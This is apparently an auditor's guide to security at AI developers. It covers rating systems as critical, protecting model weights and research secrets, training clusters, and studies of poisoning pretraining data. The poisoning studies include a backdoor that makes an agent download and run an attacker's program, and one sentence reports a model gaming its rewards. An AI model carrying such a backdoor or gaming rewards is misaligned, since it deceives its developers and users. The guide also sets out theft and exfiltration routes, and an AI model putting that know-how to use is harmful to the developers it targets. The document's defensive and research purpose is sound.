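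The team uses the highest of a system's three ratings rather than their sum because an attacker needs to cause only one kind of severe harm. Nobody at the company uses the archived checkpoints, so altering or deleting them would do no harm, and their ratings add up to 3. The human-resources system's ratings also add up to 3, and the evaluation database's add up to 5, so a company that ranked systems by their sums would guard test results more closely than a complete copy of a model that was at the frontier a year ago. Sums can still be useful within a tier, for example to decide which of the top systems to fix first.

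### Following access from one system to another

A system inherits ratings from the systems it has power over. If it can read another system, it inherits that system's disclosure rating. If it can change the other system it inherits the alteration rating, and the loss rating too if it can delete what is there. If it can grant people access, or take over the machines that administrators use, it inherits all three. For each kind of harm:

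new rating = the higher of the system's own rating and the highest rating it inherits

The team repeats this calculation until no rating changes.

The example developer's login system initially scores 1 on every harm. It stores staff names, their groups and the means of checking passwords. If it failed, training would continue and staff would lose perhaps a day of work. But its five administrators can add any account to the group allowed to read and change the weight store. An intruder who took over one administrator's account could do the same, so the login system inherits the weight store's score of 3 for disclosure, alteration and loss.

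The device-management tool is one step further away. It installs software on company laptops, including those of the five administrators, so an intruder who controlled it could send the administrators a malicious update and act in their name. The first round of the calculation might not account for this, because the login system may still be rated 1 when the team reaches the device-management tool, but the second round will. With eleven systems, ten rounds are always enough, because the longest possible chain has ten links.

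The two-person rule for copying weights might block this path, depending on how the company set it up. Control of the login system isn't enough to copy the weights if the second approver uses a physical key that the login administrators can neither issue nor replace. But the rule adds no protection against those administrators if they can create a second approver as easily as a first.

The team needs a limit on which paths to trace, because almost everything connects to everything else. For example, an intruder in the email system can send an administrator a fraudulent message, but the administrator still has to fall for it, so that alone should not count as a path. If the login system sends password-reset links by email, however, whoever controls the email system can log in as anyone, so the email system belongs in the top tier. Defence ministries make a similar judgement, and the Pentagon's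 criticality analysis includes components with unprotected access to critical ones.

### Tiers, exclusions and reviews

Systems with a final rating of 3 are security-critical. Those with a 2 are held to a lower standard, and the rest need only ordinary company security. Nine of the eleven systems in the table are security-critical, but the table leaves out the many office systems that would rate 0 or 1.

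Protecting top-tier systems takes a lot of work. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for weights and estimates that a company could introduce them in six to twelve months. Not all of them would suit every top-tier system, so the company should record the three separate ratings alongside the tier. Cluster management software's rating of 3 is for loss, so fast recovery matters more there than secrecy, while the archived checkpoints need only secrecy.

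Removing a path is often easier for the company than defending everything along it. Suppose the example developer puts the seven systems that rated 3 on their own behind a separate login system, and lets staff reach them only from dedicated machines that the general device-management tool does not control. The general login system and device-management tool then drop to 2, because the most sensitive thing they still control is the evaluation database. The number of top-tier systems stays at nine, since the dedicated machines need their own login system and management tool, but these serve only the staff who need them and can run far less software. The change is somewhat inconvenient for researchers, who now have to work on two machines.

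For each exclusion, the company should record the ratings, the access paths it checked, the evidence, the date and who accepted the decision. The human-resources entry might state that the system sends the login system only records of who has joined or left, and that an engineer confirmed this from the connection's settings. That is enough detail for an auditor to test the claim.

A review should follow any event that could change the answer:

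- weights move to a new place or a new organisation
- someone connects a lower-tier system to a higher one
- an AI agent gets new permissions
- a training run produces a model with markedly stronger dangerous capabilities
- the company changes its cloud operator or has a security incident.

It also makes sense to schedule a regular review, perhaps every three months, to catch changes that nobody reported. Reviewers should also remove designations that are no longer needed. For example, last year's checkpoints may no longer need a rating of 3 once anyone can download an equally capable model.

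### What three older rules would designate

Under FIPS 199, which NIST published in 2004, US federal agencies rate each type of information on a system as low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. High means a breach could have a severe or catastrophic effect. For each of the three, the system takes the highest rating of any information type on it. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then labels the whole system with the highest of those three ratings. The maximum rule above comes from these standards.

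At the example developer, FIPS 199 would designate the seven systems that rate 3 on their own, but it would miss the login system if the assessor looked only at the information stored there. NIST's guide to the method, SP 800-60, addresses this problem by telling agencies to consider what else an intruder could reach with a system's access-control information. But it leaves the adjustment to the assessor's judgement, whereas tracing access makes it a required step.

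US nuclear plant operators identify critical systems by starting from the functions they must protect. Under 10 CFR 73.54, they must protect the digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. The regulator's guidance calls this equipment "critical digital assets" and includes anything that provides a pathway to it. An AI developer's equivalent functions might be keeping weights and methods secret, keeping training free of tampering, and restoring work after an attack. The login system and device-management tool would qualify. So would the cluster's cooling controls, the door badges and the backup software, which the table omits.

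This approach is the least likely to miss something, but it produces very long lists. A plant can have hundreds or thousands of critical digital assets. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned the regulator to narrow the rule to assets whose compromise could lead to radiological sabotage. Industry guidance has since allowed fewer controls on equipment that affects safety and security only indirectly.

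North American electricity companies follow CIP-002, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) that sets numerical thresholds where possible. In version 5.1a, a power plant's shared control systems fall in the medium category if they could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts of generation within 15 minutes. Substations at 500 kilovolts or more are also medium, and the most important control centres are high. Companies must review their lists at least every 15 months. Related NERC standards apply many of the same controls to systems that manage access to medium and high ones, such as login systems.

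Similar criteria for a developer might cover any system that holds a full set of weights from a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any system whose failure would idle half the cluster for a day. Two assessors applying these criteria would nearly always agree. But the criteria would miss the code repository and the data pipeline, because no obvious number captures the value of an insight or the harm from a poisoned dataset.

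Companies can also design their systems to stay below a numerical threshold. Some power plants have separated their control systems so that no shared system reaches 1,500 megawatts, and one break-in now does less damage as a result. But a badly written AI criterion could let a developer avoid designation without improving security. If the criterion were based on file size, a developer could split its weights into small files that a single account could still download together.

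For a developer, the most valuable idea in these rules is the nuclear sector's inclusion of support systems, because an attacker who can't reach the weights directly will look for those systems instead. The ratings in FIPS 199 keep the list of critical systems from growing without limit. Numerical criteria work best as a minimum that a company cannot argue its way out of.

### Designating too much, and too little

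A company that designates too many systems as security-critical spreads its security staff thinly, slows its researchers, and can end up less secure. Suppose a second approver at the example developer gets 200 requests a day. Even if she does nothing else for eight hours, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and she will soon approve them by habit. Researchers who wait too long for access may start keeping private copies of what they need, which will not be on anyone's list.

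An auditor can check the records for signs that a rule covers too much, such as approvals granted within seconds or many permanent exceptions. She can also ask the company how an attacker could use each system in a sample of the top tier to cause severe harm. If nobody can explain how for a given system, it probably belongs in a lower tier.

To find systems that the company has missed, an auditor should work backwards from the weights before looking at the company's own list. She exports the permissions actually in force and notes every person, program and AI agent that can read or change the weights. Then she identifies whoever can grant those permissions and compares her results with the company's list. The search should include outside firms, because unauthorized users got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

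At the example developer, this search might well lead to the human-resources system, which the company excluded believing that it only reports who has joined or left. In the login system's settings, the auditor finds that it also sends job titles, and that anyone with the title "cluster engineer" automatically gets access to the training cluster overnight. A payroll clerk, or someone who has stolen the clerk's password, could give a friend that title. The system can therefore authorise access to top-tier systems, so its rating rises from 1 to 3 unless the company switches off the automatic link. The auditor can confirm the finding by having testers try to reach a dummy file in the cluster from a clerk's account.

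For theft, failing to designate a critical system is usually worse than designating one unnecessarily, because the company can correct an unnecessary designation at the next review but cannot get stolen weights back. The company also has a financial reason to keep its list short. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend more of it on the systems the company left off the list than on those it has already agreed to protect.

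## Model weights, checkpoints and research secrets

The example developer's weight store has the top rating for every kind of harm, but it holds only some of the copies of the model. An auditor should first find out how many copies exist and how many people can access them. A thief needs only one copy, and encryption, approvals and monitoring protect only the copies the company knows about.

### Counting the copies and the people

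| Place | Why a copy is there | Why it is hard to count |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | The cluster saves checkpoints so that a run can resume | Saving every four hours for 90 days makes 540 checkpoints, unless someone deletes the old ones |
| Research servers | Researchers fine-tune and test checkpoints | Each experiment may leave its own version behind |
| Inference servers, which answer customers' requests | Each group of chips that runs the model loads a full copy | The number rises and falls with demand |
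| Compressed versions | Smaller copies are cheaper to run | They have other names and may be a quarter of the size |
| Partners' clouds | Resellers, evaluators or licensed customers run the model | The developer may know only what the partner reports |
| Staff machines | Someone wanted a temporary copy | Nobody recorded it |
| Backups and retired drives | Operations staff copy whole systems | The files can outlast every official copy |

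A forgotten checkpoint could be as exposed as the stray copies of data that have caused serious breaches elsewhere. RAND cites the theft of a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had kept personal data on 17.5 million people, and an attack on Uber through database backups in a less secure environment.

The auditor should ask the company how many copies it has before she searches for them. If the company says 12 and she finds 40, its logs and approvals cover less than a third of the copies, and there is little point in studying how well the two-person rule works on those 12.

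The number of people with access matters for a similar reason. Suppose spies or criminals have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of successfully bribing, blackmailing or hacking any given person with access. The chance that they succeed with at least one person that year is about 63 per cent if 1,000 people have access and about 2 per cent if 20 do. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real attackers would pick the most promising targets, but reducing access from 1,000 people to 20 would greatly reduce the risk under almost any assumption.

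RAND suggests that a company at SL3 let at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them through a system that restricts output. Its experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

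An auditor also has to look for people who have access that their jobs do not suggest. Experts told RAND that even companies with several layers of defence may give certain operations or legal staff emergency access to all the encryption keys. Some of those people know little about security, and an attacker who fools one of them gets past most defences.

### Unreleased models

Some model copies in the research environment may be worth more than anything customers can use. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article written before the White House published its AI Action Plan, argues that China has the most to gain from stealing these internal models, especially those built to speed up AI research. A thief could use such a model to generate training data or help design a successor, and then transfer its abilities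 to smaller, cheaper models. The article also warns that foreign hackers could know more about the most advanced American AI than US officials do.

A theft may do less to make up for a shortage of chips than claimed, since the thief would still need computing power to run the model and train its successors. Developers have reason to protect internal models either way, because tightening security only at release leaves a model exposed while it is newest.

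An unreleased model should be easier to protect than a released one because no customers need it, so the developer can keep it off public servers and limit outgoing data much more tightly. But there is often pressure to loosen access, since researchers want to try new checkpoints quickly and evaluators may need access too. The auditor should compare how many people can access the newest internal model with how many can access the released one. If more people can access the internal model, the company has misplaced its security priorities.

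### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and reports that attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. The table groups them into RAND's nine categories. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to its maker.

| Category | Vectors | Examples | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting unpatched software or zero-days | Ready-made tools let near-beginners attack unpatched software; large stocks of zero-days suggest a state |
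| Compromising credentials | 4 | Phishing, guessing passwords | Amateurs can do it on a large scale |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking encryption, planting a backdoor | Very few can break encryption itself; ordinary bugs in login software are more accessible |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a stray copy or a neglected login route | Fairly easy once someone has made the mistake, though searching takes time |
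| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, copying a model through its answers | Experts agreed that this was very uncertain |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing into isolated networks, wiretaps | One review tied 17 sets of malware for isolated networks to suspected state groups |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins, military takeover | Ranges from the buyer of a $180 cable that can take over a computer to an army |
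| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised vendors, equipment or code | Expert opinion varied widely |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy as a job candidate | Minor criminals can threaten staff; placing candidates suits capable states |

Experts also rated how feasible each vector was for each of the five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take other attacks too. A rating of 5 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker would probably steal the weights of a well-defended developer.

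Eight of the 38 vectors got the lowest rating for every attacker up to OC3 but a higher one for OC4 or OC5. A company can reasonably leave those eight for later if it wants to stop only criminals and insiders, but not if it claims SL4. As with the security levels, the experts disagreed most about states, especially over large stocks of zero-days and over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions.

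The ratings may be too low for states. RAND points out that most advanced operations never become public, and that a state can cheaply reuse a hacking tool it has already paid to develop. The ratings also date from 2024, before AI models became so good at finding software flaws.

Strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so an auditor learns more from testing one route in each category than from testing ten kinds of phishing. RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It sets the number at two layers for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5, because an attacker with 50 zero-days can get through defences that would stop an attacker with two. To test a layer, the auditor can switch off the others in a copy of the system that holds dummy weights and have her testers attack the layer that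 remains.

### How long the copying takes

Once a thief reaches the weights, he still has to get them out, and their size works against him. The time he needs is:

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

The example developer's model has one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, for a total of 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit a second, copying the weights takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

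| Outgoing speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | 4-bit copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years | 15 months |

At the top speed, the theft could finish overnight. At the lowest speed, it would take more than a year, giving defenders time to notice, and the model would probably be out of date by the time the thief had all of it. A cap on how much data can leave the protected network forces the thief to use the lowest speed.

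RAND suggests that at SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights should be able to take out data equal to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size each year. For two terabytes of weights, that is 20 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 5 kilobits a second. At SL4, a limit of perhaps 5 per cent a year covers every connection out of the protected area. The company enforces this limit in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more, because an intruder who takes over a router could lift a limit set in software.

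The company should base the percentage on the smallest copy worth stealing. Five per cent of the full model is 100 gigabytes, a fifth of a 4-bit copy. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, a thief might get dangerous capabilities from a quarter of its weights. RAND therefore advises assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. For the example developer, 5 per cent would then be 10 gigabytes a year.

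The cap must also apply to the total. RAND gives the example of a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 42 years to take a 4-bit copy of the model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. Together, the quotas allow outflows equal to 30 per cent of the example developer's full model each year, far above the 1 per cent the same passage recommends. An auditor should add up every permitted outflow, since a company can easily set sensible individual limits whose total is too high.

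Even a good cap leaves several ways out:

- A thief can carry the weights out. At one gigabyte a second, a 4-bit copy takes about eight minutes to write to a portable drive that fits in a pocket.
- Inference servers have to send out a lot of data. If customers receive a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, that is 32 megabits a second. An intruder who could disguise weights as answers at that rate would have a 4-bit copy in about 35 hours.
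- Encryption keys are tiny. At 100 kilobits a second, a 256-bit key gets out in under three milliseconds, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs nothing else.
- Smaller models get out sooner. An eight-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes less than four days at 100 kilobits a second.

For inference servers at SL4, RAND proposes simple, dedicated hardware that passes only requests and answers, along with monitoring for large volumes of unreadable output. This makes it harder to disguise stolen data as answers, but a patient attacker might still hide it in readable text.

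The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate use. The arithmetic supports using rate limits for very large models that the company does not offer to customers, but the case is much weaker for a busy public service or a small model.

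A cap is also unusually easy to check. The auditor can send a one-gigabyte dummy file out of the protected area. Under a cap of 100 kilobits a second, the transfer should take about 22 hours. If it takes a minute, the auditor has found a route that the cap does not cover.

### The other controls, and the evidence for them

The evidence for most defences comes from expert judgement and past breaches. Nobody has compared developers that use a control with similar developers that do not, and RAND found that its experts agreed more about which measures belong on the list than about which ones improve security most. An auditor must therefore rely heavily on her own tests.

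Central storage has the strongest case because the company needs it before it can apply most of the other controls. Under SL2, weights stay on servers and off laptops. Under SL3, they stay in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. The breaches through stray copies are examples of what can happen without central storage. The auditor can check whether the company has achieved it by running its own search.

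SL3 calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve any authorised copy of the full weights, and for a fixed number of copies. Two people must also approve changes to security-sensitive code, so an attacker has to deceive or recruit two people. The rule fails if someone can force a change through in an emergency or open the files directly. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the access software takes effect, because an intruder who controls two employees' computers could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The auditor can test the approval rules by having one person try to copy a dummy model by every route she can find, including the emergency one.

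Hardened access software lets people use the weights without reading them. For example, a researcher who fine-tunes a model can send in numbers and get back the results of a calculation, while the parameters stay where they are. But even a function that returns only one chosen parameter can leak the weights, because a script can call it a trillion times. So can software that lets an engineer write his own scoring formula for the model. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and for studying the inside of a model need full access to the weights, so a company that adopts this control has to rebuild some tools or move that work to an isolated room. An auditor should ask which teams have exemptions, since researchers with deadlines will probably have asked for some.

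Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the processor that the machine's administrators cannot read. That part must create the encryption key and never release it, run only approved code, and output only the model's answers. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next big step. It would be particularly valuable to the example developer, whose cloud operator controls the machines. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for routine use on AI chips, and the available versions did not resist physical attacks. The auditor needs to establish which attacks the developer's chips protect against, and whether anyone has switched the feature off to gain speed.

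Physical security helps prevent someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive and carrying them out. SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines, with frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices. SL4 bans phones, laptops and memory sticks near the weights, and no two people can get in without further approval. Even governments struggle to keep networks isolated. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on secret and top-secret networks. Although this is one person's account, it supports RAND's advice to run software inside the protected area that constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet.

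Staff vetting probably has the weakest evidence. SL3 includes background checks for everyone and extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 per cent of convictions of employees for taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Better reporting might have stopped some of those thefts, but in most cases nobody noticed anything. Vetting is also poor at identifying people an adversary recruits later. For example, a spy can pose as a campaigner for openness and persuade an idealistic researcher that leaking a model serves the public. Vetting is still worth doing, but a company should not use it to justify giving more people access to the weights.

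### Copying a model through its public interface

Even if all these controls worked perfectly, a competitor could still copy much of what the model can do through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, and although it produces only an imitation, that may be good enough for the competitor's purposes.

Suppose he wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, which is a billion tokens, or about four gigabytes of text. If the example developer's customers receive a million tokens a second, his dataset equals about 17 minutes of normal output. A cap designed to stop two terabytes from leaving won't prevent this, because the answers are what the company sells.

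RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model. At 100 tokens a second, one account would need 116 days to collect the dataset, but a thousand fake accounts would need less than three hours. The company therefore also has to look for patterns across accounts, such as many new customers asking similar kinds of questions at the same time. It can also suspend accounts and slightly alter the more detailed outputs, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. In 2024 RAND considered such AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures.

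Model extraction, a related technique, is an attempt to work out a model's actual parameters from its answers. Researchers have used it to recover one component of several OpenAI models with normal customer access. RAND asked experts how feasible it would be to extract a whole model, and their answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Extraction is much less practical than distillation because models have so many parameters.

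Developers have good evidence that distillation works, because they use it themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used distillation to transfer reasoning abilities from its large R1 model to smaller ones. The Cipher Brief also reports that some people accuse DeepSeek of training an earlier model, V3, on ChatGPT's outputs, but offers no proof.

An auditor should test the customer interface as a separate route to theft. She could open a few hundred accounts under different names, collect answers on one subject, and record whether the company intervenes. Detection is unlikely to be perfect, because a large customer with an honest reason to send millions of similar requests looks much like a thief. The company can make copying the model slower and more expensive, but probably cannot prevent it while selling access.

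### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A model's size gives it some protection against theft, but an algorithmic insight may be too small to have any. A 100-word description of a better training method contains about 4,800 bits, which a connection capped at 100 kilobits a second can transmit in about a twentieth of a second. Participants at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 observed that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

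Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen training method gives him nothing to run, but it may help him improve every model he builds from then on, if he has the chips, data and engineers. The breaches listed by The Cipher Brief suggest that attackers already go after such knowledge. Intruders got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed design details, and a former Google employee was charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

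Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors against insights, using the same nine categories as the work on weights. Six are new:

- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- former employees who take what they know to a new job
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

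The categories for human intelligence and for unusual access to data or networks together grow from eight vectors to 16, while the category for undermining access control shrinks from four to two.

Twenty experts rated several attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes. Among the categories of attack, human intelligence worried the experts most.

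The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. A company must also protect the underlying model to a suitable level, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI instances for internal tests; software that detects intrusions | Very little |
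| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal secrecy labels; named access lists for each group of secrets; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between groups of secrets; isolated networks; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel | Severe |
| ISL5 | No remote work on insights; staff confined to one top-level group of secrets; living quarters on site | The organisation would have to change almost completely |

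The main defence at the higher levels is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose the example developer's training method combines a data filter, a change to the model's structure and a schedule for the run. Three teams could each develop one part and pass it to the others as finished software. An engineer who left the filtering team could then describe only the filter. A few people would still need to understand the whole method to fix a failed run, and the company should keep that group small.

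This hinders research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Experts disagreed about whether the benefits outweigh this drawback. Those from intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights deserve which level.

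One sensible basis for choosing a security level is how long the secret will stay valuable. If competitors will probably discover a method within weeks, ISL2 is enough. If the method should give an advantage for a year or more, ISL3 is a reasonable target for most developers now, because they can meet it and still operate much like ordinary companies. ISL4 makes sense only for a handful of insights that a foreign state would try hard to get, and preparations should start early because shielded buildings take a long time to construct.

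Internal AI tools can undo the separation between teams. A coding assistant with access to the whole code repository may explain one team's method to an engineer on another team who isn't allowed to see it. ISL4 bans assistants that run on outside servers. A frontier developer loses less from this ban than most companies do, because it can run its own model inside each compartment.

An auditor can check whether the company knows who has learned its research secrets, even though she can't count the copies of an idea. She picks one protected method and asks for a list of everyone who is supposed to understand it. She then queries the internal assistant about the method from an account outside that group, checks whether people who recently left can still access the documents, and asks a few engineers on unrelated teams what they know about it. If those engineers can explain how the method works,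 the company should treat it as less secret than it had assumed, even if the access logs contain nothing unusual.

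## Training clusters, data pipelines and the environments where AI agents work

Someone who wants to damage the example developer's model rather than copy it doesn't need to open the weight store. He can interfere with the machines that train the model, the text it learns from, the training software, or the AI agents that work inside the company. A cap on outgoing data won't stop him, because he can do the damage by adding something to these systems or switching them off.

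### The training cluster

Most of the traffic in a training cluster stays inside the building, whereas audits of ordinary data centres focus mostly on locks, generators and the traffic that enters and leaves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares common security standards with the design of these clusters and finds that the networks between AI chips lack the usual points for inspecting traffic.

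Most traffic between the chips in a training cluster goes unchecked, partly because there is so much of it. If the example developer rents 20,000 chips, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, they exchange eight million gigabits a second at full load. To inspect all of it, the company would need 80,000 firewalls that could each handle 100 gigabits a second. An intruder on one machine may therefore meet few obstacles on the way to the next.

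Each server also contains a second, smaller computer, the baseboard management controller. Technicians use it to restart the server remotely or to replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. These controllers share a management network, so an intruder there could act on thousands of servers at once. Tampered firmware can also survive the reinstallation of all other software. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting this network in the most privileged class of systems.

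In a training cluster, a job scheduler assigns programs to chips, and shared storage holds the training data and checkpoints. Cooling and power depend on industrial controllers, which office security teams rarely look after.

| Part | What an attacker could alter | What he could stop | Operator's duty on a rented cluster | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip network | Results passing between chips | A run, by cutting or slowing links | Keep tenants apart; secure the switches | Check which machines join a run; investigate unexplained errors |
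| Management controllers and firmware | The software that starts each machine | Thousands of servers at once | Isolate the management network; verify updates; limit technicians' access | Require proof of firmware versions before a run |
| Job scheduler | The program or settings of a run | Every job on the cluster | Secure the machines it runs on | Decide which people and agents may submit or change jobs |
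| Shared storage | Training files and checkpoints | Recovery, by deleting checkpoints | Keep the disks working; wipe retired ones | Control the encryption keys; sign checkpoints; keep a separate copy |
| Cooling and power controls | Temperatures and safety limits | The whole building | Nearly everything | Review test results; plan for a sudden stop |

An intruder who secretly alters a training run can cost the developer far more than an outage would. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the example developer pays $40,000 an hour for its cluster. It saves a checkpoint every four hours, so a sudden stop wastes two hours of work on average, or $80,000, plus the time spent on repairs. If an intruder corrupts the run and nobody notices for three weeks, the developer may have to discard all the training since then, worth about $20 million.

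A developer can return to an earlier version of a model after an attack only if it still has a clean checkpoint from before the attack, so it should keep a few dated checkpoints, encrypted and stored away from the cluster. Developers already need checkpoints for other reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

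The split of duties in the table is a proposal, and a real contract might divide them differently. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, counts weaknesses among the most urgent when several vendors share responsibility for defending against them. Its definition of data-centre security covers the planning, construction and operation of the building but excludes decisions about developing models. That division is a reasonable starting point, but the scheduler and the storage belong partly to each side. The Foundation for American Innovation avoided the problem by studying only clusters with one owner and one tenant.

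For a rented cluster, the simplest rule is that whoever can change a part must secure it and provide evidence that they have. The contract should set a deadline for the operator to report an intrusion, because companies otherwise use their own judgement. According to IAPS, for example, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone. The two sides should also agree in advance who may halt a run. A night-shift technician who sees something odd will hesitate to stop work worth $40,000 an hour without prior permission.

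An attacker could modify cables, cooling units or power equipment at the factory or in transit. A visual inspection probably won't reveal the tampering, so the best evidence is a record of who made each part and who handled it.

An auditor of the cluster should ask to see:

- a diagram of the management network, with a list of everyone who can reach it, including the operator's technicians and the hardware vendors
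- the firmware version on a random sample of servers, compared with the version the manufacturer signed
- the accounts and AI agents that can change a running job
- a successful restart from a checkpoint at least a month old
- the signed split of duties, and the operator's evidence for its half
- the results of the last test in which cooling or power failed.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Attackers usually aim to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger.

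*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, as researchers used to assume. That assumption implied that larger models would be harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

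The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

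This is strong evidence against relying on the volume of data for protection, but 250 is not a universal threshold. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the largest model tested was about 1/77 the size of the example developer's. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data could weaken a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

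An attacker also has to get his documents into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. Of 181,857 pages in a public web archive, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters of an openly documented dataset:

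0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try commenting on about 190,000, which is feasible with automation. The estimate depends on one set of filters, and a frontier developer's own filters could remove more or less of the poisoned text. The team also posted nothing on live sites, where bot defences might have blocked some comments.

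Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When this poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the models chose the favoured brand about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did, before any fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the effect fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. This suggests that later training removes much of the poison's effect, especially in bigger models.

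*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that issues computer commands. The backdoor was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, so the victim's own request could set off the backdoor.

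The team gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each, and counted the attack as successful on a request if any attempt produced the command. The attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of requests with the largest model, 51.9 per cent with the middle one and 13.1 per cent with the smallest. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. They also did as well as clean models on standard tests of ability (58.5 against 58.3 per cent for the largest), so an auditor who saw only those test results would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

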